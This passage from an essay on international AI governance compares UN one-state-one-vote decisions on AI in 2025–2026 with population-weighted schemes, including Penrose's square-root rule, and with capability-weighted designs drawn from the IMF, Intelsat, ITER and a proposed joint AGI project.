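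The American delegation was therefore willing to stand alone that day, but it still let the AI text through. Less than six months later it registered a "strong objection" to the establishment of the panel "as currently constituted", and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States may have changed its mind, or it may have objected to the people chosen. It may also have disliked the panel all along but thought the terms of reference were not worth a fight. The consensus of August 2025 is compatible with all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence of support.

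Adoption by consensus shows that no delegation disliked the text enough that day to ask for a vote. It doesn't show how many people support the text, because nobody has counted them. It also doesn't test equal state votes as a way of distributing power, since the weights play no part until a vote takes place.

The number of co-sponsors is a somewhat better guide, because a state has to put its name to the text. More than 140 states, over two-thirds of all members, co-sponsored the Chinese resolution of 2024, and over 120, well over half, co-sponsored the American one. These figures are strong evidence that most governments wanted the UN to work on AI, but they do not show that governments agreed on what it should do. The wording needed to attract so many co-sponsors probably helped them avoid that question.

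More specific proposals have won support from fewer states. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration at the UN that called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems before release. It attracted 22 countries. Mills reports that China, the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign.

A recorded vote gives more information but can also mislead. In February 2026, the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members as a single list. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. Someone who saw only the tally would probably have thought Ukraine doubted the UN's role in AI, when its complaint was about a conflict of interest. The United Nations account also reports that Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that a vote was held at all.

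### The divided vote of November 2026

The Second Committee's vote on the Russian draft was closer than any earlier vote in the record. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the text, which had 13 points and left out military uses of AI, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). It would endorse the first year's work of the panel and the dialogue and affirm a central coordinating role for the UN. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), adds that the draft emphasised technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and the needs of developing countries.

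The delegates' own explanations suggest a narrower dispute than the contest between American, European and Chinese visions of regulation that Mills describes. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland said on behalf of the EU that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies, probably meaning open-source software, since Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged that other delegations had criticised the draft for focusing too much on it. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages and had not intended to break the consensus.

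Most of these 57 opponents had accepted or welcomed the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, so voting against the draft did not necessarily mean opposing a UN role in AI. The 79 states in favour also had differing views. Mexico supported the text but asked the committee to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue. As its complaint shows, an equal vote is less useful to a government that cannot afford to send experts to the negotiations, a weakness that comparisons of votes with population miss.

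Diplomats from rich countries sometimes fear that developing countries will use their numbers in the Assembly to outvote everyone else. The Group of 77 has about 134 members, enough for a two-thirds majority if they all vote together, but they did not all vote together on this draft. Russia, Belarus and Mexico do not belong to the group, so if the two sponsors voted for their own draft, at most 76 of the group's members, little more than half, can have voted for it.

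Other votes suggest that the 57 votes against the AI text were unusual for the committee as well. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) shows that a year earlier the committee had approved a text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with one abstention. At the same meeting as the AI vote, it approved a draft on international trade by 134 to 3. Recorded votes themselves were common at that meeting, where 12 of the 13 texts went to one.

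The sources give different numbers of abstentions. EconoTimes, which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. Both Russian outlets give 42, and РАПСИ attributes its figures to Chumakov. The higher number looks more likely because it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same as in that meeting's vote on sand and dust storms and one fewer than in the vote on trade. The lower number gives 178. But EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on the trade draft, so it may have copied one figure into the wrong place. The UN's roll call should show which number is correct. For the 2025 session, the UN dated that document 9 December and included corrections from delegations that had voted wrongly or missed the vote.

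A smaller discrepancy concerns the date. EconoTimes gives 25 November, but Коммерсантъ had published the result before midnight New York time on 24 November.

Neither difference affects the outcome, because abstentions do not count. The draft won 58% of the yes and no votes, and 41% of all members voted for it. If the rules had required a majority of all members, it would have needed 97 votes and failed.

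The plenary was due to consider the draft in December and had apparently not done so by 5 December. It will probably reach a similar result, since the same states vote in both places. In 2025, a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East passed the First Committee by 171 votes to 3 and the plenary by 173 to 3, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). But the margin on AI is much narrower, and the draft would fail if all 47 (or 42) abstainers voted no in the plenary.

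### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, 29 states signed up in Shanghai to a new body that China had proposed. It also gives each member one vote, but its rules are stricter. Its Council must first seek consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and the quorum is two-thirds of all members.

If all 29 signatories join, the quorum is 20, because two-thirds of 29 is 19.3. If only 20 members attend and all of them vote, a decision needs at least 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. The international lawyer Magliveras calculates that any 13 members could carry a decision, which appears to be a slip. If all 29 members are present and vote, a decision needs 20 votes, and any 10 members can block it.

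Abstentions could lower the minimum again. If the Council follows the UN's practice of not counting abstentions, and 8 of the 20 members present abstain, 8 yes votes out of the remaining 12 are enough. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably have to settle this. It matters most at the start, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members the quorum is two, and Magliveras warns that a single vote in favour could then decide the outcome. That is true only if the other member abstains, because a no vote would leave the proposal with half the votes and it would fail.

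Leaving abstentions aside, the organisation requires broader support for a decision than the General Assembly does. Two-thirds of its members must take part and two-thirds of those must agree, so a decision needs the support of at least 44% of all members. In the Assembly, a majority of the half who must be present is enough, or about 25% of members, and even an "important question" can pass with about a third. The Russian draft's 58% would not have met the Council's two-thirds rule.

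The organisation's weakness is that most states, including the United States, have not signed. The 29 signatories, 15% of the UN's membership, include Brazil, Kenya, Russia, Serbia, South Africa and most of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Any state may apply, subject to the Council's approval, but Magliveras doubts that the EU's members ever will, given that they have their own binding law on AI. China has one vote, the same as Serbia, but is likely to have more influence than the voting rule suggests because it proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters.

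Magliveras thinks the organisation might produce binding principles, but he sees no prospect of binding rules from the UN's present initiatives. If he is right, a stricter majority makes sense for the organisation. Its members could also leave with a year's notice, which limits what a state could lose by being outvoted.

### Equal state votes under the six tests

The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, is more inclusive than any other arrangement in use. The places without a vote are Taiwan, a few smaller territories, and states that have lost theirs over unpaid contributions. A club such as the World AI Cooperation Organization can copy the voting rule and still include far fewer states.

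The scheme does worst on equal standing. India's vote represents roughly 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu's. Changing the quorum or requiring a larger majority could not fix this, because the disparity comes from giving each state one vote.

Whether a state's vote carries its people's authorisation depends on its government, and about half of the world's governments are autocracies. Free elections can provide that authorisation. The United States reversed its position on military AI after voters had replaced the administration that supported the 2024 text. Even if one regrets the new position, it had a kind of mandate that China's votes on the same subjects lack, though few Americans can have had the First Committee in mind when they voted.

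Votes in the General Assembly are not weighted by how much each state has at stake. A state whose economy depends on making chips has the same vote on every question as a state with hardly any computers. For a catastrophe that would threaten everyone alike, stakes are roughly proportional to population, so equal state votes also misrepresent them. Equal votes match stakes most closely when a decision affects governments as such, for instance on who may attend a conference or how to divide seats on a committee.

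The risk to outvoted states depends on the Assembly's powers. At present, 97 small states could impose no more than a recommendation on the rest of the world, and the 57 states that lost the vote in November 2026 are free to ignore the text. If the Assembly could bind its members, the same voting rule would let governments representing 3.4% of the world's population bind everyone else, and the case for a second safeguard would be very strong.

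The General Assembly has little capacity to do more than give advice and make the UN's own appointments. It created its scientific panel and filled it over American objections, an achievement for a body with so little power. But even a vote of 192 to 1 could not have made an American company delay a training run.

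## Weighting votes by population

If every state had an equal vote, governments representing 3.4% of humanity could outvote the rest. The obvious remedy is population weighting, which gives the votes of more populous states more weight. Governments would still cast the votes. The aim is to give each person the same influence on the result, but experts disagree about which weights would do that.

### Three ways to set the weights

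Under the square-root rule, a state with four times as many people as another gets twice as many votes, rather than the four times as many it would get under strict proportion. The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed the rule in 1946 for the UN General Assembly. Słomczyński and Życzkowski's *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* reports that a few small bodies have used it, including the International Genetics Federation and the World Federalist Movement.

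Negotiators can also group states into population bands and give each state in a band the same number of votes. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn chose bands for their 1950s plan *World Peace through World Law*, in which a reformed General Assembly would oversee complete disarmament. They wrote that they had "no dogmatic views" on the formula. But according to *World Parliamentary Assembly a Catalyst for Change*, they thought a "radical, yet equitable" change in representation had to come before any power to make law.

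The table compares the three methods. Its bands, made up for illustration, give ten votes to states with more than 200 million people, six to those above 50 million, four to those above 10 million, two to those above 1 million and one to the rest.

| | Strict proportion | Square root | Illustrative bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.9% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| China | 17.1% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| United States | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
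| Nigeria | 2.9% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.012% | 0.16% |

The populations come from Worldometer's *Population by country* for 2026. The shares are fractions of the 193 UN members' combined population, about 8.25 billion, so they are slightly higher than shares of the world population.

Bands are easy to explain and negotiate, but there is no mathematical basis for choosing their boundaries. They also create sudden jumps in voting power. Iraq has 48 million people and gains almost a million a year, so in about two years it would enter the next band and have 50% more votes. Proportional weights change gradually, but they also need regular revision because populations keep changing. India adds about 12.8 million people a year, roughly the population of Bolivia, while China loses about 3.2 million.

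### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose's argument starts with the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome in their own country. Suppose a country has N = 2j + 1 people, each equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. One person's vote is decisive only if the other 2j people split evenly. This happens in (2j)!/(j!)² of the 2^(2j) equally likely voting patterns, so its probability is (2j)!/(2^(2j)(j!)²). By Stirling's approximation for large factorials, n! ≈ √(2πn)(n/e)ⁿ, this is about 1/√(πj). Since j is about N/2, the probability is about √(2/(πN)).

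If everyone voted, this chance would be about 1 in 120 in Tuvalu and 1 in 48,000 in India. An Indian voter's chance would be about 400 times smaller than a Tuvaluan's, though the two countries' populations differ by a far larger factor.

In an assembly of states, a person's vote matters only if it decides the country's position and that position decides the assembly's vote. Under Penrose's assumptions these events are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The probability of deciding the country's position is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the country's population. To give everyone the same overall influence, a country's voting power should therefore be proportional to √N. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. By this reasoning, making voting power proportional to population would overcompensate large countries,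 giving an American about 190 times as much influence as a Tuvaluan.

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) reaches the same rule by a related argument. In this argument, each opponent at home cancels out one supporter, so a delegate who follows the majority represents only the difference between the two sides. If people vote independently, the average difference is about √(2N/π), where N is the country's population. This is 31,000 people in India and 77 in Tuvalu. Weighting votes in proportion to this average and deciding by simple majority minimises the average number of people who disagree with the assembly's decision.

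### Voting power and the quota

Penrose's rule concerns a state's power, meaning the chance that its vote decides the outcome, which can differ greatly from its share of the votes. The usual way to calculate power is the Banzhaf measure, which treats every possible division of the members into yes and no as equally likely. If M is the number of members, ω the number of winning coalitions and ωₖ the number of winning coalitions that include member k, then k's power is (2ωₖ − ω)/2^(M−1). This is the share of divisions among the other members in which k's vote would decide the outcome.

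Suppose that India, China and the United States formed an AI body with votes in strict proportion to population. India would have 45.6% of the votes, China 43.6% and the United States 10.8%. Under a simple majority, any two members could pass a decision. Each member's vote would be decisive in two of the four ways the other two could vote, giving it a voting power of one half. The United States would therefore be as powerful as India with less than a quarter as many votes. Under a two-thirds rule, every winning coalition would need both India and China, so the American vote would never affect the outcome.

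In a larger body, a suitable majority threshold can make members' voting power closely match their voting weight. Słomczyński and Życzkowski gave the EU's then 25 members weights proportional to the square roots of their populations and calculated their power at different thresholds. At a threshold of 62%, power and weight almost coincided for all 25. For weights wᵢ that sum to 1, they propose the approximate threshold q = ½(1 + √(Σwᵢ²)).

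If every state decided its vote by coin toss, the total weight voting yes would roughly follow a bell curve centred on one half, with a standard deviation of ½√(Σwᵢ²). The quota is therefore one standard deviation above one half. The curve is almost straight there, so a state with twice the weight has very nearly twice the chance of being decisive.

For the UN's 193 members with square-root weights, Σwᵢ² is about 0.012 and the quota is 55.5%. Życzkowski and Słomczyński also give a simpler formula based only on the number of members, ½ + 1/√(πM), which yields 54.1%. This is slightly too low because India and China are so much larger than the other members. If states voted by coin toss, only about 16% of proposals would reach the quota, but sponsors rarely put forward texts that half the members oppose.

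If UN votes were weighted by the square root of population, the exact quota would probably matter little. Penrose's limit theorem holds that, under certain conditions, the ratio between two members' voting power approaches the ratio between their weights as a body grows, even with a simple majority. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* proves some special cases. With square-root weights, no state would have more than 5% of the total. Strict proportion would give two members at least 17% each, which makes it less safe to assume that power would match weight.

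Some experimental evidence supports measuring power this way. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, people holding blocks of votes bargained in supervised chat rooms, and two standard power indices reflected the influence they had, while their shares of the votes did not. But the experiment tested only the power of delegates, and the square-root rule also assumes that citizens at home vote as if each were tossing a coin.

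### Do people vote independently?

Voters do not choose yes or no independently and with equal probability, at least in the elections that researchers have checked. If they did, India's yes vote would typically be within about 0.001 percentage points of 50%, and large electorates would produce much closer results than small ones.

Under the square-root rule, the percentage margin of victory should be proportional to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this prediction on American state, congressional and presidential elections and on European national elections. In presidential elections by state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16, and the exponents for the other elections were also much closer to 0 than to −0.5. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its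 results should have varied about a sixth as much, but they were not appreciably more predictable than Vermont's.

The rule fails because recessions, scandals and campaigns move many voters in the same direction at once. To check this, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled the congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what independent voting predicts, which is strong evidence that shared swings break the rule.

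Gelman and colleagues conclude that a person's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to 1/n, or more exactly 1/n^0.9, where n is the population of the person's country, so strictly proportional weights are about fair. On this view the square-root rule is unfair, because with a chance proportional to 1/n it would give a Tuvaluan about 190 times as much influence as an American. Weights based on the 0.9 power of population would give India about 14.5% of the vote and China about 14%. Gelman and colleagues hesitated to recommend these weights because strict proportion is simpler and gives nearly the same result.

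The data cover contests between parties in rich democracies, all with electorates far smaller than India's. An AI treaty might divide people differently. But a billion people who watch the same news are unlikely to form their views on AI independently of one another.

In defense of the rule, Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that voters influence one another but argue that the correlations vary from issue to issue and tend to weaken over time, so a voting system designed to last may as well assume none. Other defenders say that the measure expresses each voter's right to choose and was never meant as a forecast. Gelman and colleagues answer that one can treat all voters equally without treating every combination of their votes as equally likely. That seems right, and it leaves little principled support for the square-root rule.

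*On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch, 2007) proves that an assembly's result comes as close as possible to a vote of all the people when each country's weight is its expected margin, meaning the average difference between the numbers of people on the two sides. If people vote independently, the expected margin grows with √N, where N is the country's population. If a country's people share a leaning on each proposal, and such leanings are as strong in large countries as in small ones, it grows with N. If leanings weaken as countries get larger, perhaps because larger populations are more diverse, the right exponent for N can be anywhere between a half and one.

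A weak leaning is enough. Kirsch shows that the expected margin, as a fraction of the population, differs from the average strength of the leaning by at most 1/√N, which is about one percentage point in Tuvalu and 0.003 points in India. If opinion in every country typically divided 55 to 45, India's delegate would speak for a net 148 million people instead of 31,000, and weights would have to follow population closely.

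Later work, such as *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025), has tried to estimate the correlations from voting data so that a body could calculate its own weights. Doing this for decisions about AI would require opinion data from nearly 200 countries on many similar questions, and governments would argue about the estimates.

If the aim is to give people equal influence, votes should therefore be strictly proportional to population, or nearly so. The square-root rule is easier to defend as a compromise between representing people and representing states. But even with the 55.5% quota, the 164 smallest members could pass a decision though they have only about 24% of the UN's population.

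### One government casts the whole vote

Weighting votes by population can correct for differences in country size, but not for disagreement within a country. Each government casts its state's whole weight as a block, so people who disagree with it are counted as supporting its position. If the government follows the majority, this can misrepresent up to about 4,700 people in Tuvalu and up to 738 million in India, which is more than the combined population of the UN's 129 smallest members. The number can be higher where a government does not follow the majority, as many autocracies may not.

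Życzkowski and Słomczyński give an example with seven states. Three have a million people each, three have 16 million each and one has 49 million. A proposal has the support of two-thirds of the people in each of the smallest states, a quarter in each of the middle ones and 25 million of the 49 million in the largest. Only 39% of people support it overall, but it passes by 52 votes to 48 if each state's voting weight is proportional to its population. With square-root weights, it gets 10 votes out of 22 and fails, in line with what most people want.

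The example does not show that square-root weights are better in general, because changing the numbers can reverse the result. Suppose that the proposal is supported by everyone in the largest state, 7 million people in each middle state, and narrow majorities in two of the smallest states. More than 70% of people then support it. Strict proportion passes it by 51 to 49, but the square-root rule gives it only 9 votes out of 22. Strict proportion counted 24 million opponents as supporters in the first case, and the square-root rule counts 21 million supporters as opponents in this one.

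At worst, a population-weighted vote can pass something that nearly three quarters of people oppose. This happens when states with just over half the world's population vote in favor, each with the support of just over half its people, and everyone in the other states is opposed. The published result would look like the support of a majority of humanity, but opinion surveys asking the same question in the ten or so largest states would usually reveal the discrepancy.

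The direct remedy is to let states split their votes. If 60% of a country's people favour a proposal, its delegation would cast 60% of its weight for and 40% against. If weights were strictly proportional to population and the splits were accurate, the result would match a world referendum, and square-root weighting would be unnecessary. A delegation could also split its vote according to the parties' strength in parliament. This would give opposition parties a voice, which, as the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* notes, they currently lack in the General Assembly.

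A state that splits its votes loses influence if other states do not split theirs. Voting as a bloc, India would control 17.9% of the total, but a 60–40 split would leave it with a net 3.6%. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares this kind of problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating and all end up worse off. Splitting would therefore have to be compulsory. Even then, the government of a country without free elections would decide the split, and it could report unanimous support.

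A government has a better reason to cast all of its country's votes the same way when it must carry out the decision itself. A split vote on a treaty would show what the country's people think, but not whether the government intends to comply.

### AI decisions that a few states would control

If votes were strictly proportional to population, the seven most populous members could pass any decision that needs a simple majority, even though they could lose 186 to 7 under equal votes. The 17 most populous could narrowly pass a decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

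Suppose a binding limit on training large models requires two-thirds of the votes. India and China together have 35%, enough to block it. The United States and China together have only 21%, so they would need allies to stop a limit that fell mostly on their own companies. India's position would thus matter more than America's. Without India, China would need the United States and several other large states to block the limit, or at least seven large states without the United States.

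If a few states controlled the vote, they would be most tempted to abuse it when dividing the benefits of AI. The eight most populous members other than the United States have 51% of the votes, so by simple majority they could set both what American companies paid into a fund and who received the money. Equal payments per person would give these eight about half of the money, which is hard to call unfair, but the voting rule would not require them to use that formula.

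Weighting votes by population is also a poor fit for technical standards. It could let seven governments choose a test for dangerous capabilities, though the size of their populations has no bearing on whether the test works. Control by a few governments does little harm when the vote only produces advice.

The square-root rule would largely prevent a few states from controlling decisions. India and China would together have 9% of the votes, and it would take at least 44 states, even if they were the largest, to reach the 55.5% quota.

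### Population weighting under the six tests

Population weighting includes the same states as the General Assembly unless the founders change the membership. If votes are strictly proportional to population, though, the smallest members have very little influence. Tuvalu would keep its seat and its right to speak, but its vote would rarely affect the outcome. In *To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able*, the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly similarly rejects strictly proportional seats because the 128 smallest states would have only about 8% of the delegates.

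Weighting governments' votes in strict proportion to population gives people more equal standing than any other weighting. Each person adds the same amount to their state's weight, and the best evidence on how people vote suggests that their influence is roughly equal too. The square-root rule gives people less equal standing than strict proportion, but far more than giving every state the same vote.

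Authorisation is weaker when votes are weighted by population than when each state has an equal vote, because autocracies account for a larger share of the world's people than of its governments. Each government also casts all its country's votes as a block, which hides the many people in democracies who voted against their government.

Weighting votes by population reflects each country's stake well when a decision concerns a danger to everyone's life, but poorly when the effects are concentrated in a few countries. For example, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, would have 0.2% of the votes on a rule about exporting ASML's machines.

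When votes are weighted by population, small states have almost no protection from being outvoted. A two-thirds rule helps them only if some of the largest states take their side. For a binding limit, they would need a separate safeguard, such as a right to leave or a requirement that a majority of states also agree.

The scheme's greatest weakness for AI is that it ignores countries' AI capacity. The United States has most of the known AI computing power but could be outvoted on every important decision, so it has no obvious reason to join a body that could bind it. The square-root rule would make this worse by roughly halving the American share of the votes.

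## Weighting votes by AI capability or contribution

The United States might never join a world body that could outvote it on every important AI decision. Capability weighting addresses this by giving more voting weight to states with greater AI capability or larger contributions to the body. The argument for it is mainly practical. A limit on training large models works only if the states that host the computers enforce it, and companies in those states would bear most of the direct cost. If those states expect to lose the votes they care about, they can stay out and leave the body with very little to regulate.

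The record of other organisations gives this argument some support. Forethought reports that the International Trade Organization, planned in the 1940s, failed because its votes were not weighted towards Western powers, and that the United States refused to join the International Seabed Authority after failing to get the weighted votes it wanted. Forethought covers these complicated negotiations only briefly, and the United States had other objections to the seabed regime. However, Western powers accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was mostly a negotiating forum and was easy to leave. Powerful states thus seem to want extra votes mainly in bodies that could impose serious burdens on them, such as a binding limit on AI.

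One objection to capability weighting is that it gives the most votes to the states whose companies a decision would restrain. If the United States had 75% of the votes, a limit on American companies would pass only if the American government supported it. The body could still be useful, because the United States might accept a limit only if China accepted it too.

### How existing bodies weight votes

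The IMF assigns each member a quota, which determines how much money the member must provide and most of its votes. The formula that guides quotas gives a weight of 50% to economic output, 30% to openness to the world economy, 15% to the variability of a country's external receipts and capital flows, and 5% to its reserves. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 units of quota, measured in the IMF's unit of account. All members also share 5.502% of the votes equally, under an amendment reproduced in the Irish Statute Book. These "basic votes" matter most to the smallest members, such as Nauru, where they make up about 1,450 of its 1,480 votes. The United States still has about 560 times as many votes as Nauru.

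The American share is 16.49%, which is enough to block any decision that needs 85%. The IMF lists expelling a member and amending its founding agreement among these decisions. The agreement, as reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985), also requires 85% for any change in quotas, and no member's quota can change without its consent. The United States can therefore block any change that would end its veto. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium together have 15.42% of the votes, just enough to block such decisions, while Japan, China and India together fall just short with 14.85%.

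A member's voting power at the IMF differs from its share of the votes. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the Banzhaf measure of power for all 191 members. Under a simple majority, the United States has 23.26% of the members' combined power, well above its share of the votes. Under the 85% rule it has only 2.90%, the same as Japan, China and Germany. This figure understates the American veto because the measure assumes that each member is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. Under that assumption, the rare proposals that reach 85% have so few votes to spare that losing Japan would defeat them as surely as losing the United States. In practice, most members usually support a proposal by the time it comes to a vote, and then only the United States can block it alone. Petróczy finds that power and vote share match best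 at a threshold of 58% or 59%.

The United States can block amendments alone in one part of the World Bank but not in another. According to the World Bank's *United States*, it held 16.05% of the votes in the main lending arm in April 2026, which is enough for a veto because amendments there need 85%. In the arm that lends to the poorest countries, it held 9.56% at the end of 2025, which is too little to block amendments alone because they need 80% of the votes and three-fifths of the members.

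Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications network, is a closer parallel to AI because one country, the United States, led the technology and could have gone ahead alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose an international organisation because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed other governments to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. It kept the negotiations out of the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to insist on equal votes.

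Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes were based on expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%. Later members could receive no more than 17% between them, and Forethought reports that this kept the American share at or above 50.5%. These figures do not quite fit, since reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, but a starting share of about 61% would fit.

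Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the vote on top of the American share, so supporters had to win over at least some Europeans. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellite system. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

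The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, restricted the United States further. *Article IX*, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, sets out its voting rules. No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight. With 40% of the votes, the United States could keep a proposal below two-thirds by itself, but it needed three other governors to defeat the proposal.

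The agreement also specified who classifies decisions. Each governor had one vote on procedural questions. The chair ruled on whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two-thirds of the governors voting could overrule the chair, again with one vote each. An AI body could copy this rule to prevent its largest member from choosing which majority applies.

ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, weights votes by contribution. Europe has 45.6% of the vote, while China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have 9.1% each. But Forethought notes that the budget, cost sharing, new members and amendments all require unanimity, so the weights have little effect on the decisions with the most money at stake. Still, ITER shows that the United States and China can both accept small weights in a joint technology project, at least when each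 has a veto over what it pays.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives technically advanced states seats instead of extra votes. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. Thirteen seats are for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. A budget needs a two-thirds majority, which is 24 votes if all 35 members vote, so the 13 advanced states can jointly block a budget but cannot pass one alone. This approach requires a list of advanced states but not an exact percentage for each, which is a considerable advantage for AI because those percentages are so uncertain.

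### Choosing a measure of AI capability

The table uses the estimates of computing power and models from earlier sections. The "Gulf states" are mainly Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have no separate figures.

| Measure | United States | China | Taiwan | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power in the country | about 75% | about 15% | part of the other 10% | part of the other 10% |
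| AI computing power its companies own | at least 71% | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Notable AI models of 2025 | 55% | 33% | part of the other 12% | part of the other 12% |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | under half | under half | over half | almost none |

Suppose an American company puts 5% of the world's AI computing power in the United Arab Emirates. If votes are allocated by where computing power is located, the Emirates get the votes for that 5%. If they are allocated by ownership, the United States gets them, and if by use, as at Intelsat, the customers' countries do. Allocating votes by location would also give American officials influence over how many votes other countries have, because allowing chip exports to the Gulf would move votes there.

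Counting models would more than double China's weight, from 15% to 33%, just short of a veto under a two-thirds rule. But a company could release three small models instead of one large one, and someone would have to decide whether they should get three times the weight.

If votes were allocated by share of advanced chip manufacturing, Taiwan would have a majority. Counting chip design would move votes to the United States, where Nvidia is based, and counting the machines that print the chips would move them to the Netherlands. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, the IMF or the World Bank. But it has belonged to the Asian Development Bank since 1966 and remained a member when China joined in 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). An AI body could try the same arrangement, though China has more power to refuse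 it now than it did in 1986.

Money is the easiest measure to audit, and it would suit the Gulf states, which have large investment funds but make almost no advanced chips. The result would depend on how many votes each state was allowed to buy. China has 6.08% of the votes at the IMF but 26.4% at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it led in creating.

The best measure probably depends on the decision. For a joint fund or laboratory, money paid in makes sense because the members are deciding how to spend it. For a limit on training, the location of data centres is more relevant, since the host government can inspect them or cut off their power.

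### What the United States and China could pass or block

In a hypothetical body of 20 members, the United States has 75% of the votes, China has 15%, and 18 other states share the remaining 10% equally. The table shows which states could pass a decision under each rule, first without a cap and then with Intelsat's 40% cap. The cap takes 35 percentage points from the United States, which must be redistributed. If the other members receive them in proportion to their computing power, China's share rises to 36% and the 18 other states have 24% between them. If all 19 receive equal amounts, China has 16.8% and the 18 others have 43.2% between them.

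| Majority needed | No cap | 40% cap, excess shared in proportion | 40% cap, excess shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | US alone | US and China, US and 8 others, or China and 11 others | US and China, US and 5 others, or China and 14 others |
| Two-thirds | US alone | US and China | US, China and 5 others, or US and 12 others |
| 85% | US and China, or US and all 18 others | US, China and 7 others | US, China and 12 others |

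Without a cap, the other 19 members have no influence unless the rule is 85%. Even under that rule, China can block a decision only if at least one other state also withholds its support, because the members other than China together hold exactly 85% of the vote. If China's true share were 15.1%, it could veto decisions alone. Estimates of Chinese computing power are far too imprecise to distinguish 15% from 15.1%.

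With a cap, how members share the excess matters as much as the cap itself. If they share it in proportion, the United States and China could together pass any decision that needs two-thirds, and either could block one alone. If they share it equally, the United States keeps its veto, but China loses its own under the two-thirds rule, and the smaller states become worth persuading. China would presumably insist on proportional sharing.

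A lower cap could remove both vetoes. With a 30% cap and proportional sharing, the United States and China would each have 30%, and the 18 others would share 40%. Either country would need two allies to block a two-thirds decision. But this would cut the American share from 75% to 30%, and much of the reason for choosing capability weighting was to persuade the United States to join.

Basic votes like the IMF's would reduce the United States' voting share much less than a cap would. If a body of all 193 UN members distributed 5.5% of the votes equally and the rest by computing power, the United States would still have about 71%. The United States would need a partner to reach a two-thirds majority only if basic votes exceeded 11% of the total, and to reach a simple majority only if they exceeded about a third.

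### Forethought's plan for a joint AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to the chip supply chain (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). They would build AGI together and ban frontier training runs outside the project.

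Votes would follow shares in the project's equity. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

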